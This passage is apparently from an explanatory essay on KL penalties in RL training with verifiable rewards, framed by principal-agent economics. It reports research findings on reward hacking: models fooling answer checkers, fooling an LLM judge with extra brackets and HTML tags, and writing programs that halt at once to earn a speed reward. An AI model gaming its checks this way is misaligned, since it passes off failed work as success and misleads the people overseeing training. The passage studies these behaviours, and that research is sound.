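In theory, the best KL-penalized policy does surprisingly well when a checker awards 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Any two accepted answers earn the same reward, so their probabilities keep the same ratio as under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 19 percent of the time, an answer that fools the checker 1 percent of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. At β = 0.2, the best policy is correct 92.5 percent of the time and fools the checker 4.9 percent of the time. Lowering β further never raises the share of answers that fool the checker above 5 percent.

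Without a KL penalty, the objective rewards a correct answer and one that fools the checker equally, so training could end with either. The home contractor in the 1991 paper was also indifferent between tasks, but by assumption followed the homeowner's wishes. For a policy, even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of whatever the reference policy does more often. This comparison is an inference from the two models.

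Real training doesn't necessarily reach that policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines what happens when one model learns many prompts with the same parameters. From one end of the tested range to the other, exploits rose from 5 percent of the measured answers to 100 percent, and accuracy fell from 93 percent to zero. Policies trained separately for each prompt never exceeded their starting rate of exploits. So learning to exploit the checker on some prompts can apparently spread to others, even though the formula treats prompts as separate problems.

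The same paper shows that a KL penalty can do harm when training would otherwise improve on the reference policy. In a setting where training without a penalty was already reducing exploits, raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because the penalty kept the model close to its starting mixture of correct answers and exploits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise finds that a penalty guarantees few exploits only if the reference policy has few and the trained policy stays close to it.

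### What developers do

Much of the training on checkable tasks uses GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with rule-based rewards has generally dropped it so that the model can move further from its starting point. They cite the 2025 reports on Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. They add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

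*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy reward without correcting the reward. Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with rule-based rewards and ordinary PPO but no KL penalty, and their results kept improving with scale.

Other developers have kept the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI kept it to make training its Kimi model more stable. Liu and colleagues (2025) also kept it in ProRL, the recipe that introduced reference resets for language models. They reset the reference so that the penalty wouldn't outweigh the reward as the model moved away from it. Neither reason has much to do with errors in the reward, so a developer might keep a penalty even with a perfect checker.

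A third group of recipes keeps the penalty but makes it very small. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses a default β of 0.001. It also corrects the reward using the reference policy, and this correction still reduced reward hacking with β set to zero.

These examples come from developers who describe their methods publicly. OpenAI published InstructGPT's penalty coefficient, β, in 2022, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't generally disclose the penalty coefficients, reference policies or full reward functions for their current models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the most capable models are trained with the published methods, or whether a company uses a KL penalty only for some tasks.

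### Does this fit the economic prediction?

In Baker's model, a principal should use stronger incentives when a measure is less distorted. If 1/β corresponds to incentive strength, developers should use a small or zero β where a checker is accurate and a larger β where the reward is easy to exploit. Dropping the KL penalty when training on rule-based rewards fits this prediction.

Ackermann and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test, although they didn't design it to test the economic theory. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one, while in the other a small language model judged the answer. The judge was given the correct answer, but the model in training still learned to fool it with extra brackets and HTML tags. The table gives the percentage of test problems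 solved.

| Parameters | What scored the answer | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion | Rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion | Language model | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion | Language model | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. With the language-model judge, the penalty prevented near-total failure in the larger model. The smaller model gained 3.5 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The overall pattern fits Baker's model, but the strongest support comes from a single model size.

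Gradient regularization improved the results even when the rule scored the answers. If it worked only by making the model pursue a bad measure less strongly, it should have helped little there. Ackermann and colleagues think it also stops the model from concentrating on easy rewards. The rule gave the smaller model separate credit for correct answers and correct formatting, and without regularization the model focused too much on formatting.

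These results fit Baker's model, but they also fit any theory in which a penalty guards against errors in the reward. All such theories predict that developers need less of a penalty when the reward is accurate. For example, the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derived falls to zero when the proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward. The GSM8K results therefore support the general idea, but they don't show that economics adds anything to it.

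Developers may also have dropped the penalty for practical reasons, because calculating it requires keeping the reference model in memory and running it on every answer. The time saved can be small. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds and updating the model took 0.06 seconds, so running a reference model of the same size once on those answers would probably have added little time. The memory saved could matter more for a very large model.

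Slower learning is a better explanation than memory use for why developers drop the penalty mainly for rule-based rewards, since a reference model takes up the same memory when a reward model does the scoring. A model that starts at 3 percent on GSM8K has to change a lot to reach 50 percent, while a chatbot that already writes acceptable answers may not. A developer could therefore drop the penalty on mathematics without having any view on how accurate the checker is. The published reasons are more about letting the model move away from the reference model than about trusting the reward, so they fit this explanation at least as well as Baker's.

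Even a checkable task may lack an accurate measure. The Countdown models exploited a program meant to check their work. Li and colleagues cite Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reasoning models learn to exploit the tests used to check their code. In their own programming experiments, Li and colleagues rewarded both correct programs and programs that finished within three milliseconds, and the smaller model learned to write programs that stopped at once and solved nothing. They planted that flaw, so the result shows how a model responds to a bad measure but not how often real checkers are flawed.

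If such flaws are common, Baker's model would imply more restraint on coding tasks than on mathematics problems with known answers. Reported training runs without the penalty would then fit the prediction for some tasks and contradict it for others. But a developer who knows that a checker is flawed might still drop the penalty after seeing that it did nothing to stop exploits in Countdown, so a missing penalty doesn't show that the developer trusts the checker.

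Under the multitask model, unlike Baker's, restraint can be the right choice even with a perfect checker, if training displaces something that nobody measures. *Right in the Right Way* reports this kind of displacement. Reinforcement learning with a checker made outputs more correct, but they often lost the structure of human work. Imitating human examples preserved that structure but did little for correctness. In story writing, even the strongest KL penalty tested produced outputs less like human stories than those from a method that directly scored resemblance to human work.
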